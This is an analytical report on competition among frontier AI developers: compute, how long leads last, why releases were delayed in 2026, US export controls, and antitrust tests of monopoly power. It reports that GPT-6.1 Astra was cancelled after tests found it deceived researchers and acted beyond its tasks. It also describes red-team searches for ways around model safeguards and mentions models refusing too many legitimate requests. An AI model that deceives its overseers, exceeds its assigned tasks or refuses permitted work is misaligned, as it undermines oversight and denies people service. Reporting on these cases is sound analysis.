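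Pretraining relies mainly on large general collections of text, so the return to it doesn't make chatbot users' data decisive. That shift may help companies such as Google and Meta, which have private data from search, email, video and social media. User data could become more valuable if models start to learn continuously from the work they do, because, as the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out, the most widely used model would then get the most practice.

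Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that AI products differ. One customer may prefer Claude for writing code and another ChatGPT for mathematics, and many will pay for both. These differences could keep several developers in business even if one firm could serve everyone more cheaply. They also mean the market at least partly fails RAND's test that firms sell the same product.

Together, their arguments suggest that a permanent monopoly by one developer is unlikely under current conditions. The frontier may still support only a few developers, because research costs are high and customers pay much more for the best models.

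### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability score for each model. The table shows how long each record score from March to November 2025 lasted before another developer beat it.

| Model | Developer | Date | Score | Time until another developer set a higher record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 days |
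| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 7 months |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 days |

OpenAI retook the record with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and then beat its own score twice, most recently with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

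Seven months probably overstates how long o3's lead lasted. Once OpenAI's later models had raised the record, another developer could have matched o3 without setting a record of its own. The order of the top models is also uncertain, because the ranges around the old and new scores overlapped each time the record passed from one company to the other.

The record rose by about 14 points in 11 months. At that pace, GPT-5.2 Pro's two-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro equals about seven weeks of progress.

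Only OpenAI and Google set records in this period, and they also had the most compute of any developers at the end of 2025, which is some evidence that compute matters. But Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used and still spent most of the year behind.

An older comparison relies on people's preferences instead of tests. The LMSYS leaderboard shows users two models' answers to the same request and asks which is better. It then gives each model a rating, as in chess. If model A's rating is Δ points higher than model B's, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is

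1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In the ratings Korinek and Vipra recorded in November 2024, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, giving it only a 55 per cent chance of winning a comparison between the two. It led Anthropic's by 54 points and Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, by 73.

OpenAI's best model was 154 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which it had released about 18 months earlier, so its ratings had risen by almost 9 points a month. If progress was steady, its lead was about four months over Google, six months over Anthropic and more than eight months over Llama.

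That is slightly longer than the lag of about six months that Goldstein and Salib estimate for open-weight models, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A lag of six to eight months is plausible for the best open-weight models, but neither figure is from 2026, and a developer can make its lag look shorter by training specifically for well-known tests.

All these measures compare publicly available models. Patel said in August 2026 that the best model in existence had been trained in February and was still unreleased. A competitor that had just matched the best public model could therefore have been six months or more behind the best private one.

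### Why developers with much less compute stay close

The largest developers use only a small part of their compute to train any one model. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos, one of its most capable models, took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At the usual price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, that run would cost at most $330 million to $500 million. If costs had followed the trend Korinek and Vipra described, a frontier run in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion.

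Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Patel thought it used less power at any one site, though it may have used more compute in total. Training Mythos therefore cost more than its pretraining alone.

Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts of compute in total, though ByteDance has significantly more. A developer with 200 megawatts of the same chips Anthropic uses could do a pretraining run of this size in two months if it used all its compute for the run. One with 100 megawatts would need four months. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so a run that relied on them would take longer.

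Anthropic probably had about 3 gigawatts of compute at the end of July 2026, or 15 to 30 times as much as the Chinese developers. Frontier developers' compute has been tripling or quadrupling each year, so if capability depended only on total compute, the Chinese developers would be two to three years behind. Patel thought they were not far behind given how little compute they had, at least judging by public models.

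Large developers can't easily put all their chips into one training run. Patel said it was hard to coordinate training across several sites, and that giving a model more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't always improve it. He estimated that developers use about half their compute for research and only a tenth for developing the models they release.

Extra compute mainly lets a developer run more experiments. A developer with 3 gigawatts can test many new model designs and mixtures of training data at once. Most of those experiments won't lead to anything, and a follower that finds out which ones worked can skip the rest. Followers benefit most when researchers publish their methods or change employers. They benefit less when methods stay secret, and Korinek and Vipra note that AI companies have become much more secretive since ChatGPT came out.

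### OpenAI's record of text prediction

OpenAI has published direct evidence of how fast its pretraining is improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that publishing this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considered shared safety standards more urgent.

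The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the scaling law above. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text about a 37 per cent chance, GPT-4 40 per cent and the later model 47 per cent. These differences look small, but the models' abilities were very different, which is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's argument that a model with a slightly higher loss is nearly as good.

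*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, fits two straight lines to models' log-perplexity scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The data cover only 13 models, and OpenAI tested them all on its own code, so progress on other kinds of text may have been different.

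At the faster pace, the same lead in months produces a larger gap in capability. At the old rate, a developer six months ahead would have had a log-perplexity 0.011 lower than its follower's. At the new rate, the gap would be 0.078, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI's figures don't show how far ahead of other developers it is. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that a model's average loss depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, the pieces it predicts one at a time. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, even though the first model's average loss is 20 per cent lower.

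A fair comparison with Anthropic or Google would require the developers to test all the models on the same text and divide each model's total loss by the text's length in characters or bytes. The text would also have to be new to all the models. OpenAI's code is a poor choice because OpenAI's models may have trained on similar code that its competitors' models have never seen. Even a fair comparison would measure little of the benefit of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without improving its text prediction.

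### Would automated research lengthen leads?

OpenAI's acceleration is consistent with AI already speeding up AI research, but it could have other causes. More compute is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If α is 0.05, reducing log-perplexity by 0.156 in a year would take more than 40 times as much compute. OpenAI's power capacity only about tripled in 2025, and more efficient chips could not have made up the difference. The company could have devoted a larger share of its compute to pretraining, but better methods probably account for much of the gain. A commentator known as Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought that more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

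The data don't show whether people or AI systems found those better methods. OpenAI wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

Automated research would not necessarily put the leading developer further ahead in time. Suppose a developer's rate of progress depends only on how good its current model is, and one developer is six months ahead of another. The follower will reach each level of capability six months after the leader, however fast they both improve, although the gap in capability between them will grow if progress speeds up.

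The lead would lengthen if the leader also had more compute to run its AI researchers. Today a small developer can make up for a shortage of chips by hiring talented people and learning from others' results. If AI systems did most of the research, the number of researchers at each developer would depend largely on its chips. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast estimated that the number of AI workers a frontier developer can run at a given level of ability grows about tenfold a year, because the developer gains compute and each worker needs less of it. At that rate, a developer with a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the leader's compute would have as many AI researchers as the leader had 14 to 18 months earlier.

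That is longer than the lags measured so far, but more researchers don't produce proportionally more progress, since they may try many of the same ideas and also need chips for their experiments. Patel expects developers to put more of their compute into training as research becomes automated. If developers learn to use several gigawatts for one model instead of 200 megawatts, one with only 200 megawatts in total will find it much harder to keep up.

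Trailing companies can use AI for research too, including models they buy from the leader. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools, so that those companies don't improve faster than everyone else. Access was already limited in 2026. Patel complained that outsiders could not use Mythos to make AI models run more efficiently, a task that would help a competitor catch up.

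## How does control of compute affect when a capability is released?

Compute limits how soon a developer can train a model and how many customers can use it. It explains less about the delays of 2026, when developers finished several models and then restricted or withheld them, mostly because of safety concerns or government intervention. The chip shortage is clearer in high prices and usage limits.

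### From contract to customer

Anthropic normally orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so the chips it has for a new model depend on what it expected more than a year earlier. Work that needs the new cluster can't start before the delivery date in the contract. If the cluster is late, the developer can often train its next model on chips it already has, but it has to take them from other work.

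Most of that other work is research. Patel estimated in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that research takes about half of a developer's compute and serving takes 40 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it could easily have found chips for one such run. More compute would have let its researchers test more ideas before they settled on a design, which can produce a capability sooner, but they would still have had to think of the right ideas.

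A training run needs a large block of chips for a few months. Pretraining Mythos took less than 200 megawatts, or at most a seventh of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The chips have to be at one site, or at sites with fast enough connections to train together, so a developer can have plenty of compute in total and still have to wait for a suitable cluster.

Testing takes weeks but very little compute. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company used its own models to search automatically for ways around the new model's safeguards. The search took more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the work in about eight minutes. Finding and fixing weaknesses still took the company several weeks. Anthropic and outside testers, including the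 US and British governments, spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, before its release in June. More chips would probably not have shortened either process by much.

A compute shortage matters most at the last step, general release, because a popular model can use as many serving chips as the developer can spare. A draft announcement of Mythos that leaked in March described the model as "very expensive to serve", according to *What Is Claude Mythos?*, a blog post by WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models. Anthropic planned to make the model much more efficient before any general release. If engineers halve the compute needed for each answer, the same chips can serve twice as many requests, so better software can bring a release forward without a new data centre.

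### When a megawatt is worth more in research

A developer that is short of compute should use a megawatt for customers only if it is worth more there than in research. Let *r* be the extra revenue from one more megawatt of serving for a year, and *v* the value the developer expects from one more megawatt of research. It gains by moving a megawatt from serving to research if

*v* > *r*

The rent on the chips doesn't affect the decision, because the developer pays it either way. As the developer moves more megawatts from sales to research, *r* tends to rise, because it gives up its least valuable sales first. *v* tends to fall as researchers get to their weaker ideas. The developer should stop moving megawatts when *r* and *v* are equal.

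Take a developer with 5 gigawatts, about what Anthropic should have at the end of 2026. It uses 40 per cent for serving and earns $50 million a year from each serving megawatt. Suppose it moves 500 megawatts to research:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 2,000 megawatts | 1,500 megawatts |
| Research and training | 3,000 megawatts | 3,500 megawatts |
| Revenue per year | $100 billion | $75 billion |

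The developer gives up $25 billion a year and gets 17 per cent more compute for research and training.

Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026 supports the $50 million figure. At the end of July, the company had annualised revenue of $65 billion and about 3 gigawatts of compute. If 40 per cent of that capacity served customers, revenue was about $54 million per serving megawatt. Serving made up less than a third of the compute bill, and if its share of capacity was also less than a third, the figure was more than $65 million.

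However, the figure looks too high for 5 gigawatts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. It would have to grow by nearly half to reach the $100 billion in the example, which is unlikely by the end of the year given SemiAnalysis's December forecast. Elsewhere in the interview, Patel used $30 million to $40 million per megawatt. At $40 million per megawatt, moving the 500 megawatts would cost $20 billion.

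The developer would also lose less if it could charge its remaining customers more. If it raised prices by 10 per cent and still sold all 1,500 megawatts, its loss would fall from $25 billion to $17.5 billion.

Revenue from serving also pays for later research. At the usual price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for a year, $25 billion would rent 1.7 to 2.5 gigawatts, but the developer might have to wait more than a year for the chips. So it is choosing between 500 megawatts of research now and several times as much later. It has more reason to choose research now if a competitor is close behind, or if it thinks its own models will soon speed up its research.

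Patel expects developers to move compute towards research even as each megawatt used to serve customers earns more, because he thinks their executives and boards would rather build more powerful AI than pay dividends. He thinks this shift had begun by August 2026. Anthropic was adding more compute every month but no longer adding $25 billion of annualised revenue a month, so he inferred that a growing share of the new chips was going to research.

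Weaker demand could also explain the slower growth. Shareholders may resist a shift towards research now that they can see the sums involved. The podcast's host gave the example of a developer with 20 gigawatts that moves 2 gigawatts to training. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer would give up $200 billion in annual revenue.

### What to do with a finished model

Once a model is ready, it competes for serving chips with the developer's older models. The developer can release it to everyone, charge a high price, limit how much each customer uses, offer it only to selected customers or keep it for its own staff.

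General release makes the most sense when the new model earns at least as much per megawatt as the models it replaces. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, and $6 for Luna, the smallest. If customers would buy as much of either as OpenAI can supply, Sol earns more per megawatt only if it needs less than five times as much compute per token as Luna.

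A high price can make a model that is expensive to run worth serving, and can keep demand within capacity. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, about four times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. High prices favour customers who earn a lot from each answer, such as banks and software companies, over those who would find the model useful but earn less from it.

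Usage limits spread scarce capacity over more people. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and let subscribers use it at no extra charge until 22 June. After that, they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to return the model to its standard plans (Quartz, 2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of a shortage changing the terms of a release, though the shortage didn't prevent the release.

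A developer needs little compute to serve a few customers, and it can choose them for safety or for profit. OpenAI planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, but only for some customers while it added capacity. Patel said the trading firm Jane Street had an exclusive contract for an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-5.6. A trading firm may value speed more than most customers do, partly because its competitors don't have the same speed.

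A developer that uses a new model only internally keeps its serving chips free for older models and gives its researchers a better tool than anyone else has. Patel asked why Anthropic would not keep its best model six months ahead of the one it sells. Holding a model back loses sales, which a competitor with a similar model could take.

Developers don't always use a withheld model widely themselves. In August, Patel said OpenAI had not widely deployed its new Astra model even inside the company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

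### Four reasons for holding a model back

A developer may hold a model back because it lacks capacity, wants a commercial advantage, has safety concerns or is responding to the government. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and a developer has an incentive to talk more about safety than about a chip shortage. The table gives the best-documented reason in each case.

| Case in 2026 | What happened | Documented reason |
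|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Only selected organisations got access | Risk of misuse in hacking |
| Fable 5, June | Anthropic planned to replace subscription access with paid credits | Lack of capacity |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic withdrew both models | Government order |
| GPT-5.6, June | Only about 20 organisations got access | Government request |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI cancelled an October release | Failed safety tests |
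| Mathematics model, October | OpenAI published the results but not the model | Unclear |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | Anthropic paused general releases | Filters against misuse not good enough |

Commercial advantage doesn't appear in the last column. This is only weak evidence that it played no part, because a developer would gain little by admitting it. The limits on using Mythos 5 for machine-learning research are the most likely example of a commercial motive. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports that some developers thought Anthropic had hidden the limits on purpose. The limits make it harder for competitors to improve their own models. They could also have a safety purpose, if Anthropic worries about outsiders using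 the model to speed up AI development.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the model's existence leaked in March, before Anthropic announced it in April. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that could use the model's hacking skills to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the programme.

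The leaked remark about serving costs made people wonder whether Anthropic was really short of chips. The Executive Brief describes a theory that Anthropic couldn't release the model widely until it had signed large new compute deals. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic gave Fortune a different reason for the June release, saying it was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

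The June release helps to separate the two explanations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, except that Mythos 5 has fewer cybersecurity safeguards. They should cost about the same to serve, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Anthropic says that when someone asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

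Capacity may still have contributed to the delay between April and June. Anthropic began rationing Fable 5 almost as soon as it came out, so it might have struggled to serve an even less efficient version two months earlier. But the restriction has outlasted the first shortage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version was open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists in late 2026.

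### The models OpenAI kept back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are more serious in a model that works alone for long periods, because nobody checks each step.

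A shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the cancellation. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models within the same month, so it evidently had chips for new products. Cancelling a finished model also wasted what it had spent on the final training. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which suggests that customers waited only weeks longer for the improvement.

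The mathematics model is harder to classify. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That takes far less compute than serving OpenAI's roughly one billion users, so the company could have had ample compute for the papers but far too little for a public release. Safety or commercial advantage would explain the decision to withhold the model equally well. Other people could use the results OpenAI published, but they couldn't give the model their own problems.

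### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, postponing pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that someone could steal to copy it). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay.

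Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. If the next run needs about as much power as Mythos did, postponing it frees roughly 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of 5 gigawatts, for other work. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas for the model and may start the run in January with a better design.

This helps to explain why the AI Futures Project expects dangerous capabilities to be delayed so little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the essay also describes other steps that require sacrifice, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

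Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay could erase half of it. But the delay does little to hold back dangerous capabilities if research continues at Anthropic and everywhere else.

The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic commits to an experimental wait of 14 days, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90. Lifland gives these median delays, all with wide uncertainty:

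| Waiting period | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout a rapid takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

This calculation applies the longer wait to every improvement in a model, however small, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. A waiting period has more effect than a single late training run because it recurs each time a model improves. During the wait, the developer keeps all its chips but has to use an older model for research instead of its best one, which matters more as AI does more of the research.

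Amodei's essay also announced a pause on general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Because Anthropic can still use the models itself during the pause, the gap between what its researchers can use and what everyone else can buy could widen.

### What the US government asked for and what it required

President Trump's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, based on their hacking ability, not on how much compute went into them. The order expressly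 rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsory powers. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

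The directive was an export-control letter from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use the models. Commerce cited a risk that the models could reach foreign military intelligence services. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the concern had some factual basis but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

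The Commerce Department had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Anthropic disputed the need for it. Officials had told the company that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, mainly by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration uncovered only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

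Cooperating with the government before the release had not protected Anthropic. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

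OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, after what was formally a government request, it limited the model to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The group had around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best route to a wider release within weeks, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

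Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. It also says the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't check whether officials treat all developers alike. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

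Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave some support to the think tank's reading. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. The system is formally voluntary, but developers have good reason to think the government may restrict a model if they don't take part.

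### What a few weeks of delay cost

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, objected that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The record of past leads supports him. GPT-5 led for three months in 2025 before another developer's model overtook it. If a new model's lead also lasts three months, the 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its approval would use up about an eighth of it, and Fable 5's absence of nearly three weeks would use up about a fifth. The loss is smaller if competitors face the same delay, because their models arrive later too.

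A delay also costs the developer less than the new model's full revenue, because some customers will accept an older model for a few weeks and the developer can use the chips to serve that model or do research. Anthropic's revenue at the end of July was about $1.25 billion a week. At that rate, losing all revenue for the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable would have cost about $3.4 billion. The real loss must have been much smaller because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

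That upper limit is many times the cost of pretraining Mythos, which was at most $330 million to $500 million, but less than the roughly $6 billion Anthropic spent on research and development compute in the first half of 2026. Ball's argument is therefore stronger for the research budget as a whole than for a single training run. Repeated delays of several months could threaten that budget, but a short interruption doesn't.

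Ball also pointed out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world. Nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve the hundred or so companies that the government approves. If restrictions became routine, developers would have less revenue to pay for compute, and data centre owners would have less reason to build more.

Some customers might also turn to Chinese models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, reports that the share price of a Chinese AI developer on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June suspension, but one share price is weak evidence that customers were switching. As more direct evidence, the senators cited a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a breach by an OpenAI model because American models refused too many of its requests. The models' safeguards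 caused those refusals, so faster government approval would not have helped.

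## Does any firm have monopoly power under antitrust law?

No AI developer or owner of compute clearly had monopoly power under American law in late 2026. Anthropic comes closest among the developers if a court measures market share by revenue. Even by that measure, it probably had less than two-thirds of the market in mid-2026, and it had won much of that share within months. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which supply the chips and the machines that make them, have much larger shares of their own markets.

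### The American test

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids firms to monopolise a market. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and that it gained or kept that power by improper means.

A firm can have monopoly power without using it. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Supreme Court held that monopoly power depends on whether a firm could raise prices or exclude competitors if it wanted to. Low prices are therefore not a complete defence.

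Holding a monopoly and charging a high price are both legal in themselves. A firm breaks the law when it uses improper conduct to gain or keep a monopoly. According to the FTC, that conduct could be an exclusive contract, selling below cost to drive out a competitor, or in some cases refusing to deal with one. Microsoft's near-total control of operating systems for personal computers was legal in itself, but the company broke the law in the 1990s by making it hard for computer makers to install competing web browsers.

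Courts usually begin with the firm's market share, as the Department of Justice found when it reviewed the case law. They then ask whether barriers to entry protect that share. The Supreme Court has never said exactly how large the share must be. Hovenkamp (2025), in *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power*, collects the shares in the main cases, including these:

| Case | Market | Share | Monopoly power? |
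|---|---|---|---|
| *Alcoa*, 1945 | New aluminium | 90% | Yes |
| *Grinnell*, 1966 | Alarm services with central monitoring | 87% | Yes |
| *Microsoft*, 2001 | Operating systems for personal computers | Over 80%, or over 90% without Apple's | Yes |
| *Meta*, 2025 | Social networking, without YouTube | Under 54% and falling | No |

In *Alcoa*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and 33 per cent was certainly not enough. Since then, one appeal court has suggested a minimum of 65 per cent and another 70 to 80 per cent, while a third thought that a share between 50 and 70 per cent could occasionally be enough. The judge in the *Meta* case observed that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a firm with a share below 75 per cent.

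### Dominance in the European Union

EU law forbids firms from abusing a "dominant position". In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's Court of Justice defined dominance as enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Dominance can require a much lower market share than monopoly power does in the United States. The court found United Brands dominant with 40 to 45 per cent of the banana market. In *AKZO* (1991), it held that a 50 per cent share is normally evidence of dominance, and the European Commission has said that dominance is unlikely below 40 per cent.

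Dominance is legal in the EU too, but a dominant firm has more duties there than a monopolist has in the United States. For example, charging unfairly high prices can be an abuse under EU law, although the Commission rarely brings such cases.

A large market share is weaker evidence of monopoly power in a new market. When Microsoft bought Skype, the combined company had 80 to 90 per cent of one narrow market for video calls. In 2013 the EU's General Court still upheld the Commission's approval of the deal, partly because shares can disappear quickly in a sector with short innovation cycles. An AI developer accused of dominance would probably rely on that judgment.

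### Which products belong in the market

A firm's market share depends on which products a court counts as part of the market. The best-known example is the Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1956). Du Pont made almost 75 per cent of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20 per cent of all flexible packaging. The Court decided that customers could replace cellophane with foil, waxed paper and other materials, so the relevant market was flexible packaging and du Pont had no monopoly.

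Competition authorities often use the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one firm controls a group of products and raises the price by a small but lasting amount, typically 5 per cent. If so many customers would leave that the rise loses money, the group is too narrow and the authorities add the closest substitutes. For a price rise of *t* and a profit margin of *m*, both as fractions of the original price, the rise loses money if the firm loses more than this fraction of its sales:

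*t* / (*t* + *m*)

In mid-2026, Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that served customers, while a megawatt usually cost $10 million to $15 million a year. At $50 million, its margin was 70 to 80 per cent before other costs. With a 70 per cent margin, a 5 per cent price rise on Claude alone would reduce profit if more than 6.7 per cent of sales went elsewhere (0.05 / (0.70 + 0.05)). Many businesses already use several developers' models and could easily move that much work, so a market that contains only Claude is probably too narrow.

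The shortage of compute complicates this, because if other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic can replace the ones who leave and lose nothing by raising prices. But the test concerns a lasting price rise, and Anthropic and its competitors are all adding capacity.

It is also possible to define a market too broadly. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so some of them will be ready to switch at the price it already charges. Many economists think the Supreme Court overlooked this in du Pont, and they call the error the cellophane fallacy. If some customers find Claude too expensive and use a weaker model, that alone doesn't show that the two models compete closely.

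A court also has to decide whether to count what a company makes for its own use. The three percentages in *Alcoa* were all measures of Alcoa's share, which was 90 per cent of new aluminium, 64 per cent if the total included recycled metal, and 33 per cent if the court also left out the aluminium Alcoa used in its own products. The same question applies to AI chips, because Google and Amazon make many chips for their own data centres.

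### The HHI and the 1,800 mark

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A single firm with the whole market gives an index of 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value.

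American agencies use the index to decide which mergers to examine closely. Under their 2010 guidelines, they presumed a merger was illegal if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered these figures to 1,800 and 100 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) notes that this restored the level used before 2010. The agencies also presume a merger is illegal if it gives one firm more than 30 per cent of the market and raises the index by more than 100.

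The 1,800 threshold was still in use in 2026. The Trump administration kept the 2023 merger guidelines in February 2025, when the FTC chairman argued that frequent changes damage the agencies' credibility. Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still using the guidelines but might revise them later. The guidelines don't bind courts, as the FTC said when it published them. They apply to mergers, so concentration above 1,800 isn't illegal in itself, and a market above that level may not contain a monopolist.

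### The index for AI compute

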